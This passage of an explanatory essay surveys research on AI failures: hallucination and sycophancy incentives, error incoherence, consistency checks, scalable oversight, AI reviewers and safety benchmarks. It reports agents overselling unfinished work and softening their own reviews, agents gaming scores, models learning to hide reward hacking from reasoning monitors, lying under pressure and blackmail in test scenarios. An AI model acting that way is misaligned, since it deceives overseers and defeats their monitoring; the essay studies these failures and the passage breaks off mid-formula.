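The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* applies the same idea to mistakes that make AI systems look stupid. It describes a hypothetical military drone whose training data showed soldiers in hats and civilians with bare heads. The drone learns to shoot people in hats, and one day it shoots a child wearing one. A drone with poor aim might also hit a child, but only by accident. Better aim would make such accidents rarer, but it would make the drone that shoots at hats more dangerous.

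According to the essay, invented answers and flattery are real examples of the same kind. A model can produce the words "I don't know" and can disagree with a user. If it does neither, this is probably because guesses and agreement earned higher scores in training.

Invented answers are good evidence for this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model therefore gains by guessing, however unsure it is. As with hiding a failure, a large enough penalty removes the advantage. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold is 75%.

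The choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Average score if errors cost one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −0.51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.04 |

The older o4-mini answers more questions correctly than the newer model, but it also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in each question, the newer model answered more questions correctly than o4-mini. It had evidently been declining to answer some questions it could get right, so how often a model guesses depends partly on how it is told guesses will be scored.

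Models also err more often by guessing than by refusing, as we would expect from such scoring. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested the model Qwen3-32B on each question several times and counted a question as solvable if the model got it right more than half the time. The model answered a question it couldn't solve in 20% of cases and refused one it could solve in 3.4%.

Making up a fact to cover ignorance is a failure of aim, but the ignorance itself is usually a failure of ability. Kalai and colleagues show that pre-training produces false statements even when the training text has no errors, because some facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. No change to the reward can supply a birthday that the model never learned.

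Birthday questions also show that the test for scatter can mislead, because a model that consistently guesses can give scattered answers. In an earlier version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who looked only at the dates would diagnose inconsistency, but the model had guessed every time, despite the instruction.

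The evidence on flattery is more mixed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In a standard idealisation, training multiplies the probability of each answer by eᵝʳ, where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting. After training, it will agree 73% of the time if *β* = 1 and 88% if *β* = 2. If it agreed only 1% of the time before training, *β* = 1 would raise this to 2.7%. Training therefore has the most effect where the model was already undecided.

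The three researchers then checked what real reward models favour. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement with the wrong hint increased on those questions and decreased on the ones where corrections scored higher. The scores predicted whether errors would increase or decrease, which is strong evidence of a failure of aim. Their definition also excludes mistakes the model makes when the user expresses no opinion, since those could come from ignorance.

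But human raters don't favour flattery as consistently as the essay implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements. People more often preferred the more agreeable answer, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. For false claims about morals or personal relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in one collection and −2.3 in another. Training on the collection with the negative margin would, if anything, teach a model to disagree with such claims.

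Some flattery also has a cause outside training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A developer can leave out the profile without retraining the model.

### Is every software bug misalignment?

One commenter on the essay asked why its view wouldn't make any departure from ideal behaviour an alignment problem, even an ordinary bug in old-fashioned software. The commenter thought alignment had become worth studying because it described a new kind of failure, in which a machine would be actively hostile.

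The Codex definition partly answers this question. If a payroll program rounds wages incorrectly, rewording the request won't produce the correct calculation, because the program doesn't contain one. The bug is therefore a failure of ability. A chatbot that invents a birthday can already say that it doesn't know, so its failure is at least partly due to something other than ability.

The boundary isn't sharp, though. The definition treats a little further training as a way of drawing out what a model can already do, but nobody has specified how much training counts as a little. The essay also stretches its idea to include a coding agent that recorded all the right answers to a quiz in one voice and all the wrong answers in another. It suggests that the agent may not have understood why this spoils the quiz, which would make it a failure of ability.

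The Codex definition of misalignment doesn't require hostility, and invented answers and flattery don't involve any. Someone who reserves the word for hostile machines won't count most of the essay's examples, but can still accept that the model could have done better and that its training rewarded something else.

### Measuring how far errors scatter

Statisticians have a way to separate errors that lean from errors that scatter. Bias is the difference between a system's average answer and the true one. Variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. If error means the average squared distance from the truth, then:

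error = bias² + variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define the incoherence of a system's errors as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the system always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose the true value is 10:

| The system answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
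| 8 or 12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The system that always gives 12 and the one that gives 8 or 12 have the same error, but averaging several answers improves only the second. Averaging four at a time cuts its variance from 4 to 1. For the system that gives 10 or 14, averaging four cuts the error from 8 to 5, and no amount of averaging will bring it below 4.

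Hägele and colleagues, most of them connected with Anthropic, tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions about how a model would act in situations that matter for safety. They usually answered each question at least 30 times. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function.

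The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors in the longer attempts were still more incoherent, even though accuracy was about the same. The questions may still explain some of the difference, if a short argument can support only one or two of the possible answers and a long one can support any.

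Model size had no consistent effect on how incoherent errors were. Among the Qwen3 models, errors on easy questions became less incoherent with size, while errors on the hardest questions stayed about as incoherent or became slightly more so. In the imitation task, larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, so their remaining error was more incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues took this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their plain-language summary, they give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

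### What a small share of bias can hide

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that incoherence is only a ratio, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with tiny variance and far smaller bias would score close to 1, but so would a model with huge variance and moderately large bias. The score therefore doesn't measure how much damage the bias does. For example, a drone could hit every child in a hat even if most of its shots missed in random directions and variance made up nearly all of its error.

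Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, published a point-by-point reply. He apologised for the original summary, which he called sloppy in places, and revised it to make clear that the measure concerns only the make-up of the errors. But he defended the paper, arguing that if bias is a small part of a model's error, any wrong goal the model pursues will probably differ between copies of the model and change over time, which is better than a consistent wrong goal. He made an exception for goals that training directly taught.

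That exception covers invented answers and flattery, and probably overselling too. The paper divides bias into two parts, how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. The researchers believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, where right answers and software tests defined success. They worry that the second part would come to dominate wherever the objective is badly specified, since greater capability should shrink both the first part and the variance. Their results therefore can't show how common failures of aim are on work that graders find hard to check.

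RobertM also complained that the paper ignores deceptive systems, which would behave well until they had a chance to do otherwise. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. He is right about the classification, but the measurement would miss the bias because, as RobertM said, a deceptive system would look friendly and "incoherent" while researchers were testing it.

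RobertM also objects that bias can come from a lack of ability, as it did in the small models that imitated the step-by-step program badly. A system that always says 12 may have a faulty method, or it may have learned that people like to hear 12. The formula separates random errors from consistent ones, but we can tell whether a consistent error is a failure of aim or of ability only if we know what training rewarded.

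### The Go program, the easy questions and the oversold work

| Failure | Does it succeed on some attempts, or when asked differently? | Do errors lean toward what training rewarded? | Do errors scatter? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo loses its rings of stones | Sometimes, with far more search | No, since losing earned nothing | No | Ability |
| GPT-6.2 Astra fails about a dozen easy questions | Hardly ever on those questions, but usually on close variants | Rarely, as far as anyone can tell | No | Ability, on a few particular inputs |
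| Weaker models fail easy questions | Often | Rarely, as far as anyone can tell | Partly | Consistency and ability |
| Agents oversell unfinished work | Yes, they usually admit the gaps when asked directly | Probably, toward looking finished | No | Mostly aim |

How KataGo's failure is classified depends on how broadly one describes the task. KataGo nearly always succeeds at judging whether a group of stones is safe, so its lapses look like a problem of consistency if that is the task. But it usually fails if the task is to defend a ring against someone who knows the trick. The classification also depends on the description for a model that always fails on one picture. The narrower description is more useful to the developer because it identifies which inputs cause the failures.

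Overselling is the least certain case, because an agent that admits a flaw may not have noticed it earlier. The record of its work can help show whether it had. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) sorted more than 3,600 failures by AI agents and separated mistakes in reasoning from cases where the agent had the relevant facts in front of it. In one of the latter cases, GPT 5.4's instructions stated that a certain column did not exist in the database, but the agent matched the phrase "stable economic conditions" to that column anyway and ran its query. However, a language model did the sorting, and people checked only random samples. The model's results were almost identical from one run to the next, but it could have made the same mistake each time.

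Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. A failure of ability calls for training on the missing cases, more computation, a better tool or a person to do the job. For a failure of consistency, the user can ask several times and compare the answers. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models from 2025 answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also removed some right ones, so a developer who cares only about accuracy has a reason not to do it. Asking repeatedly would do little for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets almost no extra questions right when it has four tries. It also doesn't help when an agent's first attempt does something that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

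Repetition doesn't help with a failure of aim either, because twenty flattering answers will agree with one another. The developer has to change what earns a high score, for example by penalising confident errors or giving credit for admitting them. But a different scoring rule can't teach an agent to recognise flaws that are beyond its ability, and punishing it for missing them may teach it to add vague warnings to everything.

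Wei Dai, a computer scientist, argues that a failure of ability may be more dangerous than a lack of effort if people hand research on AI safety to AI systems. Users can notice a lack of effort even on fairly easy tasks, so developers will hear about it and have reason to correct it. The systems might then try as hard as they can and still get the hardest problems wrong, with solutions that look right both to people and to the systems themselves.

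## How can a person check a system that is better than they are at the task?

Looking at a solution again is unlikely to help if it already looks right to both the person who asked for it and the system that produced it. But a person who can't tell whether an answer is right can sometimes tell that two answers can't both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds a general method on this idea. The tester finds a rule that the correct answers to several related questions must obey, asks the system those questions separately, and checks whether its answers obey the rule. If the answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, though the tester doesn't learn which.

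Suppose a forecasting system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win the cup without getting through the group stage, so the true chance of winning can't be the higher of the two. Whatever the true chances are, the errors in the two forecasts must add up to at least 10 percentage points. If the forecasts had been 50% and 80%, this check would have found no error, even if Argentina's true chance of winning was 5%.

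Wang and colleagues had in effect run such a check on KataGo when they recoloured a stone or two to break a ring.

### A chess engine, a forecaster and a bail adviser

Fluri and colleagues began with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than people. It estimates the result of a game on a scale from −1, a loss for the player to move, to 1, a win. Some changes to a position shouldn't affect this estimate. For instance, turning the board 90 degrees makes no difference to the game if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning. The estimated result should also stay about the same after the engine's recommended move, because the estimate already assumes best play.

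| Change to the position | Positions | Estimate shifts by over 0.05 | By over 0.25 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but sometimes drastic. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. A novice could tell from the two numbers that something was wrong, even without being able to say what.

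Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions before answering cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But an algorithm that gradually altered positions to make Leela less consistent found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. As engines get stronger, random testing may therefore find almost no failures even though an opponent who deliberately searches for them would still find many.

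Later work on Stockfish, another top engine, supports the view that its inconsistency comes mostly from too little computation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises two such studies. One found deviations for every rule it tested, on more than 40,000 positions. The other reproduced these deviations at the same shallow search depth, but found the engine much more consistent when it searched deeper. It reported that each position had a depth beyond which the deviations disappeared.

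Hu and colleagues also tried the idea on six language models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models are not superhuman at chess, and even the most accurate differed from Stockfish by about 3.3 pawns on average. The researchers asked each model to rate 500 positions without pawns and the same positions turned by 180 degrees. No model's two ratings were within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often rejected the turned boards as illegal. Averaging only the pairs that a model rated would have hidden most of these failures, since one model's average would have included only 32 of the 500 pairs.

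Even an expert can't grade a forecast when it is made, because the correct answer doesn't exist yet. Fluri and colleagues assembled 380 questions, most from an existing dataset, and tested two older OpenAI models on 1,220 variants of them. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
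| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For example, a forecast for the men's 100-metre world record must not be slower for 2036 than for 2032. Random variation doesn't explain most of the failures. When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found by rewording.

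The high figures for Bayes' rule come from a much stricter test than the check on opposite events. The rule states that P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A), since both sides are the chance that A and B both happen. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. The check on opposite events allows a difference of up to 0.2. GPT-4 may also have been worse at conditional probabilities.

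In the bail experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo read the records of 1,560 real suspects and decided whether each should get bail. The researchers made ten altered copies of each record, changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model denied bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. The researchers suspect failures were rarer here because each case contained only a few facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. Even if the model applied such a rule consistently, its decisions could still be legally wrong.

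A program that answered "50%" to every probability question would pass the checks on opposite events, rewording and Bayes' rule, but it would be useless. Consistency is still some evidence of accuracy. In later work, Daniel Paleka and other colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it. If a system gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a one-dollar bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Forecasters that lost less money this way also tended to predict the results more accurately.

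### Practising on narrowly superhuman models

Consistency checks can expose a mistake, but they don't help a non-expert get better work out of a system. In the 2021 essay that used GPT-3's health advice as an example, Ajeya Cotra proposed that researchers practise giving non-experts that help, using models that were already better than some people at a task. Her basic design, which she called sandwiching, uses a model that is better at the task than one group of people and worse than another. The less able group supervises the model, with whatever tools and help the researchers can devise, and the more able group judges the result. For example, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes code, and programmers would then mark the code.

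Cotra wanted tasks that no program can score. Go doesn't qualify because its rules already provide a reliable score, even though AlphaGo Zero plays moves that top players might not recognise as good.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth added a condition, which Cotra endorsed, that the experts take no part in the training and that none of their data be used in it. Otherwise the experiment would not resemble the situation it is meant to prepare for, in which nobody is more capable than the model. But he thought the project would most likely fail because people can't reliably evaluate results. If human approval defines success, training will select for work that looks good to the supervisors, who may not understand their own needs well enough to ask the right questions.

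Cotra agreed that this was a major problem, but answered that researchers had a reason to go beyond collecting approval, because a team whose non-experts matched the experts would have a far more impressive result. She also accepted that success might require new concepts, but thought that trying would help people find them. A commenter in the same discussion compared the problem to drawing up a contract. A business owner knows what they want and their lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. Even after centuries of practice, the two of them together usually write a worse contract than an owner who knows the law.

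Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Yudkowsky preferred this line of work to most others, but objected to supervising the model only from outside. GPT-3 contained much medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. He wanted researchers to find that knowledge directly, and expected disaster if superhuman systems were still as opaque as GPT-3. Cotra replied that her programme could include both kinds of research.

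Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed more sharply about whether success would carry over to stronger systems. Cotra argued that if the same tools worked in several fields, and for supervisors of different abilities, there was no particular reason to expect them to stop working when a model became slightly better than the best people. Yudkowsky warned that such success might depend on conditions that would not last. For instance, the model in the experiment might be too weak to understand its supervisors' psychology in detail, or the training might have put little pressure on it to find their blind spots. His warning applies more strongly to a system far beyond its supervisors than to the slightly better model Cotra had in mind.

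Hubinger worried that getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice would take a lot of engineering specific to medicine, so he preferred to ask researchers to make it answer honestly. Cotra thought this would lead them to correct errors people could already spot, while the interesting challenge was to get the model to provide something people couldn't. Hubinger said he hadn't considered that and found the proposal more convincing, though he still expected some useless product engineering.

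Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first test of sandwiching in 2022. People chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions outside their expertise and questions about passages they had too little time to read. They did substantially better with the model than without it, and better than the model alone. The researchers judged the answers against known correct ones instead of asking experts. They didn't train the model on the participants' judgements, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model can learn which mistakes people accept, which was Wentworth's concern.

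### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model in place of a human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on labels produced by a model at about the level of GPT-2, mistakes included. GPT-4 performed better than the weaker model, a result researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. With an adjustment that gave more weight to its own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. GPT-4 apparently already had much of the ability it needed, and the weak labels were enough to show which task to do.

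They measure it by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

recovered share = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A recovery of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

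In 2026 Anthropic set nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The agents worked with a small teacher and a somewhat larger student, whose task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and recovered 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

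The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but not programming. When Wen and colleagues adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's real training system, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they hadn't drawn out the model's own judgement well enough. They also note that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

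The agents also looked for ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often the right one, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On the programming questions, they worked out how to group solutions by the model that had written them, and which groups were more often correct. Limiting the number of scored submissions stopped this kind of cheating only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

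Wen and colleagues could measure all this because they had the correct labels and hid them from the agents. Nobody has such labels for the questions people most need help with. Anthropic later had Claude train other models to do better on public tests of alignment failures such as deception and flattery. On deception, Claude's best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. These tests also produce a score, but its accuracy depends on how well they define deception.

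The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some alignment research is easier for people to check than other kinds. Some aims to improve a measurable score, and some is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to check because people mainly have to think it through, and researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. Carlsmith points out that we judge a human colleague's work partly by how they produced it, and we usually have good evidence that they were trying to get it right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so people have to rely more on judging the work itself. He proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

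Oversight also becomes less reliable as the gap between supervisor and system grows. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to mislead it. They considered a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, at which the stronger player in an ordinary game is expected to score about 91%. They estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debates, but at most 13.5% of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding sabotage hidden in code. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. The difference between the games suggests that a supervisor gains a lot from choosing a good format, such as having two systems argue against each other.

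### What do AI reviewers catch?

Users can also ask another AI system to check the work. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code that other models had written. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

Bugs are easier to identify than the half-finished projects Greenblatt described in his essay for Redwood Research. He found that a separate copy of the model gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if he told it to be critical and not to trust the existing write-up. Reviewers often told an agent that it was greatly overselling its results. Instead of fixing the problem, the agent might reply that the missing part was "future work" or a documented limitation, and the reviewers often accepted this. The agent conceded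 much more readily when a human even hinted that something was missing.

Reviewers missed cheating much more often when their instructions didn't describe the kind to look for. A persuasive write-up occasionally fooled even reviewers who had such a description. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes wrote instructions that led to a gentler review. There were also false alarms. Greenblatt once asked a model to look for issues, and it took the request as a hint that there was one and kept asking him where it was.

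The reviewers' ratings could also be a surprisingly poor guide to how much an agent had achieved, partly because agents that cheated got less done but their work looked better. This matters if a user runs several agents on the same job and has a reviewer pick the best result, as Greenblatt sometimes did. If nine honest agents earn ratings between 5 and 7 and one that cheated earns an 8, the reviewer picks the one that cheated. Running more agents raises the chance of getting a good solution, but also the chance that one of them will fool the reviewer. Wentworth's objection to training on human approval therefore also applies to choosing between results, even when no training is involved.

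Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own projects, and he doesn't count how many faults the reviewers missed. Still, his experience suggests giving the reviewer the original instructions and the files first, and showing them the agent's account of its work later.

### When a check becomes a training target

A developer who finds a useful check will be tempted to train the system to pass it. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild version of this by instructing GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the rule about opposite events fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those caused by rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and consistency with Bayes' rule didn't improve. Although the model wasn't trained, the result is a small piece of evidence that passing one check doesn't necessarily make a system more consistent in general.

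Training for consistency can work, though. One method from Anthropic's agents rewarded the student for making matching predictions when the order of two answers was swapped. If it predicted an 80% chance that people prefer A to B, it should predict a 20% chance that they prefer B to A. A student that always predicted 50% would match perfectly, so the agents multiplied the reward by how confident the prediction was. This method recovered 0.93 of the gap on the hidden labels. The labels make the result convincing, because a student that was consistently and confidently wrong would have earned the same reward.

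The danger is greater when the check means reading what a model writes while it works through a problem. OpenAI found in 2025 that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model's reward hacking by reading its reasoning, and that this worked much better than monitoring only the model's actions and results. But when the researchers penalised the stronger model for what GPT-4o found in its reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

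Google came across a similar effect by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a small training run, not part of any model Google released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

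If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement even though the model was cheating more.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So the penalty, rather than training in general, probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

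Leaving an agent's reasoning unpenalized may not be enough to keep it honest. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. As with hiding a failure, if the monitor misses enough violations, breaking the rule can earn more reward on average than following it. The agent then has a reason to treat the rule as an obstacle, and further training can make it better at avoiding the monitor. Baum argues that such rewards can also favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent convinces itself that what it wants to do is allowed, even if nobody grades the reasoning.

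This argument is about incentives and doesn't show how often real training produces such agents. A better monitor reduces the reward an agent can expect from violations, and a developer can sometimes remove the opportunity for them, as Thaman did by taking away access to the grader's files. Baum accepts that better monitors help but expects a contest between monitor and agent in which even one loss for developers might be unacceptable. Separate training in following safety rules may not solve the problem either, because an agent that can tell this training from its ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during that training.

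## Do more capable models behave better when they are measured?

If more capable models misbehaved less, developers' monitors would have less to catch. To find out whether they do, researchers need a measure of behaviour that doesn't simply rise with capability, and several well-known safety tests don't provide one. For example, a model that can explain why it is wrong to read a friend's diary knows what people think about doing so, but it might still read the diary if it had access.

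In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far safety tests overlap with tests of ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They then gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety test. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match exactly, −1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

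| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful acts in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

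The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were much like additional ability tests. A developer could raise all three scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. More capable models tended to do worse on the tests of what models did rather than what they knew. The researchers suggested this distinction between knowledge and behavior but warned against relying on it without measuring each new test.

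The scoring formula can affect the result as much as the questions do. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. A model that gives every answer a 90% probability and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while an equally well calibrated model that gives every answer 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. In the comparison of language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a formula that isolates calibration had a correlation of only 0.20.

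These models are now old, and the correlations describe them and not today's systems. The method still works on any new test.

### Accuracy and honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to separate a model's beliefs from its statements. It counts a statement as a lie if the statement contradicts the model's own belief and would mislead someone. To find the belief, the researchers ask about a fact several times in neutral terms, and they treat the model as having no belief if its answers disagree. They also give the model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.

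The researchers wrote 1,500 such cases. Among the models whose lying rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

Two features of the test may exaggerate the decline. A model with no stable belief about a fact can't lie about it, so a small model may look more honest because it knows less. Some cases also test whether a model will write something false for its user to show to others. Complying is what the user wants, and larger models are generally better at following instructions. Neither point excuses the lies, but both suggest that larger models have more opportunities to lie, not necessarily a stronger tendency to do so. The researchers attribute the higher honesty scores to developers'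 design and fine-tuning decisions.

### A correlation that shrank

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Two had scoring problems that would mislead anyone who compared models by their scores alone.

R-Judge tests whether a model can tell which records of agents' actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right in 52.7% of its warnings, for an F1 of (2 × 0.527)/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower.

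AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models on this benchmark. It is a small model that got 30% on hard science questions where guessing would get about 25%, so it may have scored as safe partly because it wasn't capable of completing the harmful tasks.

The audit also compared the models' exam results with their conduct in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Across 21 models, the rank correlation between capability and good conduct was −0.44. On a separate test of customer service tasks, the correlation between capability and success was 0.60. More capable models tended to do better at customer service but behave worse in the fictional scenarios, which would be alarming if the pattern held up.

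The researchers then added 19 more models. The correlation between capability and good conduct was only −0.16 across all 40 models, and 0.07 among the new ones alone. If capability and conduct were unrelated, the correlation among *n* independently chosen models would still typically differ from zero by about 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.22 for 21 models and 0.16 for 40. The original correlation across 21 models was therefore about twice as large as chance would typically produce, while the correlation across all 40 was about as large as chance would typically produce.

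With only seven models, two unrelated benchmarks typically show a correlation of 0.41 in either direction by chance. When the audit had covered seven models, two of its benchmarks appeared to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many published claims about how behaviour changes with scale are based on fewer than ten models.

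Striking early results also tend to shrink because researchers follow up correlations that look large, and chance has often helped make them so. Models from the same developer share data and methods, so 21 models provide less evidence than 21 independent ones would. But the larger sample doesn't prove that the original finding was a fluke, because the margin of error on the change between the two correlations includes zero.

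### How much effort does a larger model need?

Comparing models from many developers mixes the effects of size with the effects of training. Canale reduces this problem by giving models of different sizes in one family the same corrective training, then measuring how much of it each needs to reach a fixed safety target. In his framework, the effort for a given risk grows as a power of model size:

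*B* = *aN*ᵅ

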